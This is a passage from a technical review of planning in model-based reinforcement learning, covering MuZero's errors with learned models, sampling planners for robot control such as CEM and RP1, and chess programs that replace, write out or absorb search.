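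| Where the agent searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore comes during training, and even then the search can be shallow. In most tasks, agents that searched only two moves deep learned about as good a prior as agents that searched deeper, and in Sokoban and Go they still learned a reasonable one.

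In a separate test on seven of the tasks, excluding Go, searching at test time added 7.4 percentage points over using no search. The agents normally used 10 to 50 simulations, and raising that to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points. With more search, scores improved slightly on Sokoban and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, but fell on Minipacman.

Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the exact simulator, which removes model error. The median gain over the normal agent was only about 2 points, even with 625 simulations. Scores in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the agent cannot see on the screen. In Minipacman mazes that were not in training, scores began to fall after about 125 simulations with the learned model, and they still fell with the simulator, starting at 3,125.

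The remaining errors come from the value estimates and the prior. Breadth-first search, which expands every action and ignores the prior, performed very badly even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and playing the one with the highest value did much worse than following the prior. Hamrick and colleagues think the value network makes larger errors after actions that the agent rarely takes. A planner that tries every action and picks the one with the highest estimate will often choose an action because the network overestimated its value.

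### Why the prior protects the search

The learned model is also least accurate for actions the agent rarely takes. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 agents on Breakout, Lunar Lander and Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), and compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the real ones. When the agent chose the actions, the predictions were almost exact over one or two steps but worsened steadily over longer sequences, even within the number of steps used in training. They then tested every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, and found larger errors for sequences the agent was less likely to play.

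In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also evaluated inaccurately the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because a search is unlikely to choose a good plan if the model underestimates its value.

To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and scored each leaf by random play inside the model. Without the learned prior, this search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, it played better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than with the exact model. In Breakout it never beat the prior, although the complete MuZero agents, with their value networks, scored higher than their priors in all three games.

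In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also found smaller value errors along the searched paths when the prior guided the search. So the prior reduces the number of simulations needed, as it does in AlphaZero, and also keeps the search where the model is more accurate. The second effect weakens as the search grows, because under AlphaZero's selection rule the search eventually tries even actions with a very low prior.

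### Past the fifth step

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. They studied 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 × 15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Their models were small, with three residual blocks for the board games and two for Atari, while the original MuZero had 16. They trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, instead of 800 or 50. The number of simulations at which their agents run into trouble may therefore not apply to the full-size MuZero.

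In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for a few imagined moves and were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts blurred or vanished sooner, and the reconstructions became much worse beyond five steps. In Go and Gomoku, the search trees were on average about 15 moves deep with 400 simulations and about 30 with more than 10,000, which is three and six times the five steps used in training.

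MuZero's dynamics network is recurrent. It applies the same layers once for each imagined move and is trained to a depth of five passes. Although MuZero plans explicitly, it relies on the same depth extrapolation as implicit planners when it searches more than five moves ahead. It also has no recall, since the real observation enters only at the root and each later pass receives only the previous hidden state and the next action.

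Suppose each pass adds an error ε and multiplies the error already present by L. After k passes the total is

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

| Error with ε = 0.01 | 5 passes | 15 passes | 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| L = 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 11.8 |

After five passes the two networks differ little, so a loss over five steps is only slightly lower for the stable one. After 30 passes, only the stable one is still usable. MuZero rescales every hidden state so that its numbers lie between 0 and 1, which rules out an error as large as 11.8, but a state within that range can still represent the wrong position.

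Guei and colleagues' measurements look more like the stable case. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the errors stopped growing after about 100 steps, though at a higher level than in the board games. In Gomoku, the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves after the game had ended, so searching past the end did little harm.

### Does averaging cancel the errors?

Guei and colleagues explain MuZero's strength by the averaging in the tree. If an action's true value is μ and the estimate on visit i is off by δᵢ, then after n visits its average is

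$$\mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

If the second term shrinks to zero, the search still converges on the best action, as UCT does with exact rules. This looked plausible in Go, where single value estimates became less accurate with depth but the average over 15 or 30 successive steps was much more accurate, apparently because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

In Pong, averaging changed almost nothing. The estimates were still wrong in the same direction, and averaging does not correct a shared error, as with KataGo's misjudged rings. The argument for averaging holds only if the errors for each action have a mean of zero.

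Suppose one action is truly worth 0.60 and another 0.55, but the model overrates the second by 0.10 on every visit, so that it appears to be worth 0.65. Let the prior be 0.8 for the better action and 0.2 for the other, and use AlphaZero's rule with c = 1. The search spreads its visits so that the two scores stay about equal, which gives these numbers:

| Simulations | Visits to the better action | Most visited action |
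|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | the better one |
| 800 | about 360 | the worse one |
| 10,000 | about 1,500 | the worse one |
| 1 million | about 16,000 | the worse one |

Up to about 570 simulations, the prior outweighs the faulty values and the agent plays the better action. Beyond that, it plays the worse action, which receives a growing majority of the visits. An unlimited search always chooses the worse action and loses 0.05 each time. If the model had overrated both actions by 0.10, it would have ranked them correctly and the error would have been harmless. That may be why the model's bias did not hurt the agent in Pong, although the game is also so easy that the agent got nearly the maximum score anyway.

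Even errors that average zero over all positions can mislead a search, because the search selects which positions it visits most. If ten moves are equally good and the model independently overrates or underrates each by 0.1 with equal probability, at least one is overrated in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. The search concentrates on the overrated moves, so the average value at their parent position is about 0.1 too high. Guei and colleagues' measurement could not have detected this effect, because they averaged values along the moves of recorded games. They also compared the values with the network's own estimates from real observations, so an error common to both would not show.

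In their tests of playing strength, searching with more than 400 simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands. The models for the board games were more accurate, which probably explains much of the difference between the games. Having an opponent may also help, because the search favours moves overrated for one side at one level of the tree and for the other side at the next, so part of the bias cancels.

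*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) gives an error bound for MuZero-style search that makes the same distinction. One part of the error is the difference between the true return and the model's return. The other is the difference between the model's return and the estimate from a finite number of simulations. More simulations can shrink only the second part.

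### Searching with an estimate of the error

A planner could avoid the mistake in the example if it had a measure of how unreliable each value is. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, add such a measure to the tree. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from too little data, and more experience would remove it. Their search passes up a variance along with each value:

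$$\mathrm{Var}[\nu_k] = \mathrm{Var}[\hat r_k] + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\nu_{k+1}]$$

Here ν is the return that a simulation passes back up the tree, and r̂ is the predicted reward. The formula treats errors at different steps as independent, but Oren and colleagues also give a looser bound that does not. Each node stores σ, the average of the resulting standard deviations over its visits, and the search replaces Q with Q + βσ. The agent seeks out unfamiliar states when β is positive and avoids them when β is negative.

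In the example, suppose σ is 0.01 for the better action and 0.08 for the overrated one. With β = −1, their adjusted values are 0.59 and 0.57, and the search chooses the better action. If σ for the overrated action were only 0.03, its adjusted value would be 0.62 and the search would still choose wrongly, so the method helps only if the uncertainty is large where the error is large.

Oren and colleagues propose a negative β for avoiding overestimates, but they tested only positive values, which are for exploration. One test was Deep Sea, a grid with a single worthwhile reward in the far corner. An agent that moves at random on a 50 × 50 grid finds the reward about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Their version of MuZero solved Deep Sea, while ordinary MuZero could not. Their theory assumes that the learned predictions are right on average, so it does not cover systematic bias.

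*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) casts doubt on whether such uncertainty estimates stay reliable over long rollouts. Berger and colleagues studied the world model of Dreamer, an agent that learns its policy from imagined experience. They trained five extra networks to predict the next hidden state and used their disagreement to estimate uncertainty, a common method. When a 50-step rollout began in an unfamiliar state, the disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, even as the predicted body positions drifted further from the real ones. The rollouts had returned to familiar regions of the hidden space, where the five networks agree. These regions also tended to have high rewards, so the model overestimated rewards. MuZero trains its model differently and was not tested, but a search that penalises disagreement would miss errors of this kind.

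*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) addresses this problem by making uncertainty part of the predicted state, so that it accumulates over the rollout instead of depending only on how familiar the latest state looks. In tests on four kinds of world model, this measure detected drifting rollouts that earlier measures mostly missed, and acting on it led to safer choices.

Other planners guard against model errors more directly. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) describes a tree search that passes the worst value across a set of possible models up the tree. This protects the agent if the set contains the real environment, but a large set can make every risky action look bad. In physical puzzles, *ICPRL* (2026) searches only over the first action and, in some games, lowers the scores of actions the model is uncertain about. *Q-Learning With World Models*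 (2026) keeps its trees short so that errors build up over only a few steps.

Short trees do not remove errors in the values at their leaves. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added a search three steps deep to MR.Q, a control agent that normally acts without one. MR.Q's model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, which benefits from search on most of the same tasks. Yet MR.Q's normalised score fell from 1.46 to 0.67 on the Gym tasks, which involve controlling a standard set of simulated bodies. The search took actions that the policy network would not have taken, so the policy network's own actions were missing from the data. Training still computed values for those missing actions, and the value estimates became too high.

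Chang and colleagues then trained ten value networks and used the lowest of their estimates. With this and a few smaller changes, the searching agent scored 1.54 on the Gym tasks. On a set of humanoid tasks with hands, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.31 for the original agent. On the DeepMind Control Suite, another standard set, it scored 0.81, while the original agent had scored 0.84 without search.

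## Planners for robot control: the cost of imagining with a neural network

MuZero's search branches on a list of possible moves, but a robot arm has no such list because its motor commands are continuous. Many robot planners therefore don't build a search tree. They sample whole sequences of commands, predict where each one leads, and sample again near the best ones.

### Sampling whole plans

The planners compared here mostly work from camera images. An encoder turns the current image and an image of the goal into hidden states. A latent world model then predicts how each command changes the hidden state, without generating an image. The planners usually score a plan by the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal's state, where lower is better.

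The cross-entropy method (CEM), a standard planner of this kind, starts with a bell curve for every number in the plan. In each round, it samples several hundred plans from these curves, uses the model to predict the outcome of each, and keeps the best-scoring tenth, called the elites. It then sets the mean and width of each curve to those of the elites. After the last round, the robot usually executes the mean plan.

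Suppose the plan is a single number and the best value is 0.8. If the first curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the elites have a standard deviation of about 0.10 in the first round and about 0.007 in the second. A real plan is harder to narrow down because it contains many numbers (125 for one robot-arm task), and a plan with a good command can still be bad because of its other commands.

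MCTS keeps a record for every position it has reached, and plans that begin with the same actions share the records for those steps. CEM keeps only the means and widths of its curves, and it has no equivalent of UCT's bonus for rarely tried actions. As the curves narrow, CEM in effect stops trying plans far from the mean, even if one of them is better.

### The cost of one decision

CEM often runs with the settings from the opening section's robot example, as it does in *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026). With 300 candidates, five imagined steps and 30 rounds, each decision takes 45,000 model steps. Each imagined step covers five motor commands, so the plan covers 25. According to *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), the published Push-T controller of LeWorldModel, a small latent world model, executes all 25 before planning again. That is 1,800 model steps per command, compared with 9,000 if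 it planned again after every five commands.

A planner can evaluate candidates in parallel only within a round. In each round, the planner in *RoboJEPA* (2026) splits the candidates among several GPUs, then gathers their scores to select the elites. It also starts each search from the previous plan, shifted forward in time, so later decisions need fewer rounds.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, noticed that common planners re-encode the current image and the goal in every round, although neither changes. Encoding them once cut a 30-round search from 11.5 to 4.7 seconds without changing the chosen actions. Their timings imply that each round originally spent about 0.23 seconds on the unchanged images and 0.15 seconds on the candidates.

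### Cutting the search without retraining

More samples help at first. On Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) reports that CEM succeeded 35% of the time with two samples, 74% with 16, 83% with 32, 89% with 128 and 87% with 256.

Li and colleagues looked for the point where more search stops helping. Their method, SufficientPlan, does not change the world model or the planner's update rule. It runs the planner on the same practice problems with a reduced budget and with the full budget of 9,000 candidate plans, then counts the problems solved under only one of the two budgets. It accepts the reduced budget once it estimates at least a 95% probability that the success rate drops by no more than two percentage points. Otherwise it tests more problems, up to 100, or tries a larger budget.

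They applied this to 16 pairs of planner and task. Besides Push-T, the tasks were Reacher (moving a two-link arm into a target position), Cube (picking up a cube and placing it) and TwoRoom (reaching a goal through a doorway). The table shows success on new problems for two of the five models. In INTACT, a learned actor proposes a plan and CEM then refines it.

| Task | LeWorldModel: budget kept | Success, full → reduced | INTACT: budget kept | Success, full → reduced |
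|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 50% | 85% → 88% | 26.7% | 95% → 94% |
| Cube | 13.3% | 71% → 74% | 3.3% | 98% → 100% |
| Reacher | 80% | 82% → 82% | 3.3% | 85% → 100% |
| TwoRoom | 30% | 91% → 91% | 3.3% | 100% → 100% |

The 16 pairs kept 30% of the budget on average. Of these, 14 lost at most two points, and the largest loss was six points. INTACT kept 9% on average and the other four models kept 37%, so a learned proposal replaces much of the search but not all of it. On Push-T practice problems, INTACT's actor alone succeeded 83% of the time, CEM without the actor 92%, and the two together 96%.

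The certificate is weaker than it sounds, because the method checks the evidence repeatedly and stops at the first favourable result. For one model on Push-T, it accepted a budget after 20 problems with a probability of 0.956, but the probability was only 0.51 on all 100 problems. Time also falls less than the budget. On Cube, the same model needed a fifteenth of the candidates but took about a third of the time, 10.9 seconds per episode instead of 34.3.

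### Better scores, worse plans

In INTACT's Reacher test, planning succeeded every time with one round of CEM but only 85% of the time with 30. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found the same effect in seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In those combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. The model's confidence in the plan kept rising while the plan got worse, much as MuZero's search comes to select an overrated move.

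Other failures come from searching too little or too poorly. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) separates cases where the planner missed a good plan from cases where the model scored one incorrectly. With an improved version of CEM, the planner missed a good plan in 19 of 25 failures on one model and 14 of 18 on another. In *IMWM* (2026), replacing the learned model with the real simulator barely helped CEM, and CEM did slightly worse on one task. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) reports steady gains from more samples for a planner that first chooses intermediate goals.

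So CEM can miss good plans even when it searches enough to find plans that only look good. A smaller budget guards only against the second problem. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) tests a rule for determining during the search when to stop, which reduced the number of rounds by 6% to 27% on three tasks.

### RP1: learning how to improve a plan

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, replaced CEM's resampling with a small neural network, RP1. It starts from a plan of zeros and repeats three operations eight times:

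1. It rolls the current plan through the world model.
2. A critic, a network trained on recorded episodes, estimates how many steps would remain to the goal. Differentiating this estimate shows how each number in the plan affects it.
3. The RP1 network takes the plan, the estimate and these derivatives, and returns a change to the plan.

RP1 uses nine rollouts, one for the initial evaluation and one for each of its eight iterations, compared with 9,000 for CEM. It is still an explicit planner because its world model is separate, but its update rule is a looped network with the same weights in every iteration. RP1 learns how to rewrite a whole plan, whereas Thinker, the system of Chung and colleagues, learns which futures to inspect.

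The critic matters because distance between hidden states can be misleading. Sommer and Schilling prove that a world model can predict perfectly and still rank two goals in the wrong order. Stretching the hidden space along one axis can change which goal is nearer, yet a model stretched the same way predicts just as well. In TwoRoom, a spot just behind the wall may look close even though the agent has to go through the door to reach it.

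These are the success rates with LeWorldModel:

| Task | CEM with distance | CEM with the critic | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 25 steps away | 84.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Reacher, strict tolerance | 80.3% | 63.3% | 95.3% |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0% | 80.0% | 92.7% |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |

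The Cube scores make the planners look better than they are, because a robot that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time at 25 steps and 45% at 100. With a second world model, RP1 had the highest score in every test except the easier TwoRoom task, where it scored 98% and CEM with the critic scored 100%.

Learning part of the planner does not guarantee success. Two earlier planners that learn to modify or imitate a hand-written sampling method had success rates of only 21% and 47% on strict Reacher, using 256 rollouts. RP1 trains on the predicted outcome of its own plans and has no hand-written planner to imitate.

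On Cube, RP1 used a thousandth as many rollouts as CEM but was only 13 times faster when one planner had the GPU to itself, because the GPU evaluates many of CEM's candidates at once. When 50 planners shared the GPU, each had less of its capacity for evaluating candidates, and RP1 was 67 times faster than CEM.

RP1 can also exploit errors in the world model. On Cube, LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed, and RP1 planned such grasps. Sommer and Schilling let RP1 act in the simulator, trained the world model further on the recorded episodes, including the failures, and retrained RP1. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0%, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the second world model. Refining a plan more than eight times made no noticeable difference.

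### DeepJEPA: thinking longer about each imagined step

CEM and RP1 both use a fixed amount of computation for each imagined step. *DeepJEPA* makes the transition network a loop that can run one to four times per step. Running it four times on every step would raise the number of passes per decision from 45,000 to 180,000.

That extra computation did not improve results on average. The adaptive version in the table decides whether to run another iteration for each candidate and each imagined step. It learns when to do so during training, based on whether another iteration brought the prediction closer to the real next state.

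| Task | 1 iteration | 4 iterations | Adaptive | Average iterations, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 84.0% | 82.7% | 85.3% | 1.03 |
| Cube, one cube | 79.3% | 78.0% | 79.3% | 1.00 |
| Cube, two cubes | 72.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 1.26 |
| Cube, three cubes | 74.0% | 74.0% | 77.3% | 1.22 |
| Push-T, longer horizon | 10.7% | 9.8% | 11.6% | 1.02 |

The network had trained with four iterations, so this is not a failure to extrapolate beyond its training depth. The paper's explanation is that CEM uses only the ranking of the candidates. Suppose the worst elite has a cost of 4.0 and the best rejected plan 4.1. If another iteration changes no cost by more than 0.04, every elite keeps a lower cost than every rejected plan, and CEM's next round is the same. Extra iterations matter only when they move a plan into or out of the elite set. With three cubes, four iterations turned failure into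 success in five of 150 episodes and did the reverse in five others.

The evidence for the adaptive version is weak. The standard deviation of success rates across training runs was 1 to 9 points, larger than most differences in the table. The researchers also tried five stopping thresholds and reported the best one for each task. With three cubes, the best threshold gave 77.3%, while the other four gave 72.7% to 74.7%, about the same as a single iteration. However, the network did use extra iterations more often at contact, when small prediction errors matter most. On Push-T, the share of imagined steps with more than one iteration rose from 1.2% just before the robot touched the block to 9.0% when it made contact.

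### A tree of half-finished plans

A diffusion planner needs no step-by-step world model. Diffuser, the best-known one, starts with a whole trajectory of random noise and removes the noise over many passes through one network trained on recorded trajectories. This resembles implicit refinement, except that the network refines a draft of the plan itself. Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* that the gains from extra denoising steps level off early, whereas MCTS keeps improving with more simulations.

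Their planner, MCTD, combines the two. It divides a trajectory of, for example, 500 steps into five segments, and each node of its tree is one partly denoised segment. The branches differ in how strongly guidance pulls the segment towards the goal, from not at all to strongly. After adding a segment, MCTD makes a rough version of the rest of the trajectory by skipping most denoising steps. It scores the result with a hand-written formula that rewards reaching the goal early and penalises impossible jumps. It then uses the UCT rule to choose where to continue the search.

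To test their argument, Yoon and colleagues gave each planner a growing number of denoising steps in large and giant mazes. MCTD approached perfect success in the giant mazes, while Diffuser gained little from more steps or from more random samples. The main results for a point-like robot, with planning times from the group's later work, were:

| Planner | Large maze | Giant maze | Time to plan in the giant maze |
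|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 44% | 0% | 6.4 s |
| Diffuser, best of many random plans | 34% | 4% | not given |
| Diffusion Forcing, no tree search | 74% | 50% | 45.6 s |
| MCTD | 98% | 100% | 264 s |

The random sampler used about as many denoising steps as MCTD, so computation alone does not explain the difference. But part of MCTD's lead over Diffuser comes from Diffusion Forcing, the newer method it is built on, which settles the early part of a trajectory first. Diffusion Forcing is therefore the fairer comparison, and it reached 50% without a tree. Without the early-to-late order, MCTD's success in the giant maze fell to 18%, even with the tree.

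*Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of the long planning time by running many branches at once, updating the tree only after each batch, and planning with coarser trajectories. In the giant maze, it planned in 2.4 seconds, faster than Diffuser, and still always succeeded. In the large maze, however, its success rate dropped to 80%.

The tree search is also limited by what the network can generate. In one test, the network was trained only on 100-step trajectories, but the mazes required more than 200 steps. With regular replanning, MCTD still solved 90% of the medium mazes but only 20% of the large ones, where Diffuser solved 34%.

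### Where the savings come from

On Cube with LeWorldModel, the reduction in rollouts from CEM to RP1 has two sources. Li and colleagues cut CEM from 9,000 rollouts to 1,200 with no loss of success, so about seven eighths of the original rollouts were unnecessary. RP1 needs 133 times fewer rollouts than the reduced search, and this further reduction comes from learning. On Reacher, CEM's rollouts could be cut by only a fifth, so nearly all of RP1's advantage there comes from learning.

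Training RP1 for Cube took 12,000 updates on batches of 256 problems, with nine rollouts per problem, or about 28 million rollouts in total. RP1 saves that many rollouts after about 3,000 decisions compared with CEM's full budget, or after about 23,000 compared with the reduced budget. These figures exclude the critic and the computation of derivatives. Sommer and Schilling also used 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, goal distance and world model to choose which trained version to keep.

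RP1 is also less general than CEM, because it needs retraining for every new world model and every new goal distance, whereas CEM's update rule stays the same. Nobody has measured how badly RP1 would fail on an unfamiliar task, because its tests used new episodes from the environments it had trained in. CEM could also fail on an unfamiliar task, because it relies on the same learned world model. If that model wrongly predicts that a missed grasp lifts the cube, CEM can choose that grasp too.

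## Chess: search outside the network, written out by it, or absorbed into it

RP1 used extra training to reduce the rollouts needed for each later decision. Board games are good for measuring how far training can replace search, because a program's strength is easy to rate and its search is easy to enlarge or remove.

### The exchange rate in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, always with a search tree of 64 nodes. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another to compute Elo ratings. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%. For the best networks at each training budget,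 ten times as much training added about 500 points, until their play was perfect.

To find the exchange rate, Jones took snapshots trained on the 9 × 9 board and let each play with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Each snapshot became stronger along an S-shaped curve. Jones then looked for the cheapest combinations of training and search that reached a given rating. Ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much test-time compute, or

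$$\text{test-time compute} \propto (\text{training compute})^{-1.18}$$

By this formula, reducing a 512-node search to a single node takes about 200 times as much training, and at that point no search is left for further training to replace.

Training more to search less is worthwhile only if the program will play enough moves. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fits a new formula to one of Jones's curves, gives a figure of about 4.12 million operations per node, so a 64-node search takes about 264 million. Suppose the network took 10¹⁵ operations to train. Ten times the training takes another 9 × 10¹⁵ operations and saves about 246 million per move, so the total compute is lower only after about 37 million moves. Jones had expected an improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training, because a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve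 decisions across all the positions that may arise.

The rate comes from one small game, which a network can learn to play perfectly in about three hours on a single graphics card. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a different relation between training compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, perhaps because of the games or the network design. So the factor of 15 may not hold elsewhere.

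In chess, training would have to replace far more search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network with 6.3 million parameters that learned from self-play in 2.5 days on eight GPUs. Its rating is 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. If Jones's rate held in chess, reaching the higher rating without search would take about 18,000 times as much training, or 122 years on the same machine. A network this small would probably stop improving long before then.

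### Four designs for chess

A faster route is to learn from an engine that searches well. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to predict an engine's evaluations and then let it play without a tree search. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model called MAV on similar data. They used it in an external MCTS and also trained a version that writes out its search as text. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, introduced DiffuSearch, which fills in future moves and positions before it chooses a move.

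| Design | Training data for chess | Elo rating | Computation for one move |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree search (Ruoss and colleagues) | 15.3 billion move evaluations | 2299 | about 30 passes, 270 million parameters |
| MAV with outside MCTS (Schultz and colleagues) | 54.3 billion move evaluations | 3209 | up to 2,000 calls, 2.7 billion parameters |
| MAV with written search (Schultz and colleagues) | the same, plus written search trees | rises with the size of the tree | one long call, 2.7 billion parameters |
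| DiffuSearch (Ye and colleagues) | 6.6 million positions with their best continuations | 1995 | 20 passes, 7 million parameters |

Each group ran its own tournament, so the ratings are not on a common scale. All four designs learned from Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, which uses search. They reduce or replace search at test time but still depend on it to prepare their training data.

### Predicting the engine's verdict

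Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds, which would have taken 24 years on a single processor. Their transformer receives a position and one move, and predicts which of 128 ranges contains the mover's chance of winning. To play, it evaluates each legal move separately, about 30 in a typical position, and chooses the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

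The largest network rated 2299 and its teacher, Stockfish, 2711, so the network would be expected to score about 9% against Stockfish. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, played in the same tournament. They rated 1992 and 2418 when they used only their value networks to compare the positions one move ahead, and 2470 and 2858 with 400 simulations. Training had therefore produced a player that was stronger without search than AlphaZero's value network, but 400 simulations still raised the other two programs' ratings by 440 to 480 points.

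More layers helped only up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a smaller network while keeping its parameter count constant. It solved 79.5% of a set of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Enlarging the main network also had diminishing returns. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters gained 234 points, and going from 136 to 270 million gained only 40.

A network that plays without search can fail to finish a won game. The training data give every forced mate a winning chance of 100%, so a mate in three is rated no higher than a mate in five. The network also has no record of its previous moves, so it can switch between winning plans without completing any of them. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%, so the program relied on Stockfish's search to finish its games.

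Ruoss and colleagues' searchless network rated 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which they call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. The gap may arise because people often resign in lost positions, whereas programs play on and perhaps punish tactical mistakes more reliably. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that online ratings run well above tournament ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested these searchless networks in slow games, which would settle whether they play at grandmaster level.

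The strongest searchless players now come from Leela. Its recent networks are transformers that learn to reproduce how often a search visited each move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of them, BT4, used a single pass per move and won all five games against a human rated above 2100. This is good evidence that BT4 is strong, but not that it plays at grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* argues that imitating a search is the wrong training for playing without one, because the training games contain positions that a searching player reaches, while a weaker searchless player gets into different ones. It proposes further training by self-play without search, with the game's result as the reward.

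### A language model that supplies its own rules

MAV does everything a chess program normally needs except the search. Given a position and a move as text, it writes the new position, lists the legal moves with a value for each, and names the best one, in a single call. The external MCTS uses the written position as the next node, derives the prior from the five highest values, and uses the highest value as its estimate for the node. Like MuZero, the combined system plans in a learned model, but anyone can read its states and check them against the rules.

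The model updated the board correctly almost every time on puzzle positions, and 99.6% of the time on randomly generated boards that would never occur in a real game. If errors were independent at that rate, a line of ten moves would be entirely correct 96% of the time. Schultz and colleagues' search discards a node if the text breaks the required format, but this check would not catch a well-formed description of the wrong position.

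| Simulations | Elo rating | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2923 | not given |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 s |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 s |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 s |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 s |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 s |

From 100 simulations onwards, each doubling adds about 50 rating points, with no sign of levelling off by 2,000. But at 2,000 simulations a move takes 12 minutes, even with 16 model calls running at once. Full-strength Stockfish was rated 3474 with two seconds per move. Schultz and colleagues also warn that their rating scale comes from fast games, whose time limits MAV with MCTS could not meet.

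Search adds much less to MAV than it added to the network with 6.3 million parameters. MAV gained 286 points from 2,000 simulations, an average of 26 per doubling from a single node, while the small network gained 1,593 points from 100,000, an average of 96. One would expect this if training had already absorbed much of what search can find, as Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected of MuZero in Atari. However, the two rating scales differ, and points may be harder to gain near the top.

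### The search as text

To have MAV write out the search itself, Schultz and colleagues turned search trees into text and trained the model further on a mix of 40% search trees and 60% its original data. The model lists its values for the current position, picks the most promising moves, writes out the position after each, evaluates the replies, and passes the results back up by minimax. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position (the breadth) and how many moves ahead to look (the depth). In one example, the model first rated a queen move to d6 highest. After following its three best candidates one step further, it switched to a queen capture on g6, the only winning move.

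Strength rose with the length of the text up to the largest tree tested, which had breadth 4 and depth 2. Such a tree contains at most 21 positions, so the experiment doesn't show where the gains from written search level off. The training trees went only to depth 3, and nobody tested whether the model could write a correct search deeper than that. On 5,980 positions, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, though such a tree can still contain wrong values.

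This version also had trouble finishing games. The search examples did not include the quickest wins, and the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly when winning. Schultz and colleagues therefore stopped its games once either side had a decisive advantage, which makes its ratings less comparable with those of the outside search.

### DiffuSearch: filling in the future

DiffuSearch starts from the current position and a row of blank tokens that stand for its next move, the resulting position, the reply, and so on for four moves. The network fills in all the blanks at once, then erases the tokens it is least confident about and fills them in again. After 20 rounds, it plays the first move in the row. Because every token can attend to every other, the predicted later moves and positions can change the choice of the first move. The network trains on lines in which Stockfish plays both sides.

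With 100,000 training games, DiffuSearch rated 1995. A network of the same design that predicted only the next move rated 1467, and adding MCTS with 100 simulations raised its rating to just 1469. In tests with 10,000 games, the accuracy of MCTS stopped improving after about 50 simulations, which Ye and colleagues attribute to errors in its value network. That network was poor, since a player using it alone rated only 1078. These results are therefore weak evidence against explicit search with a good value network, such as Leela's.

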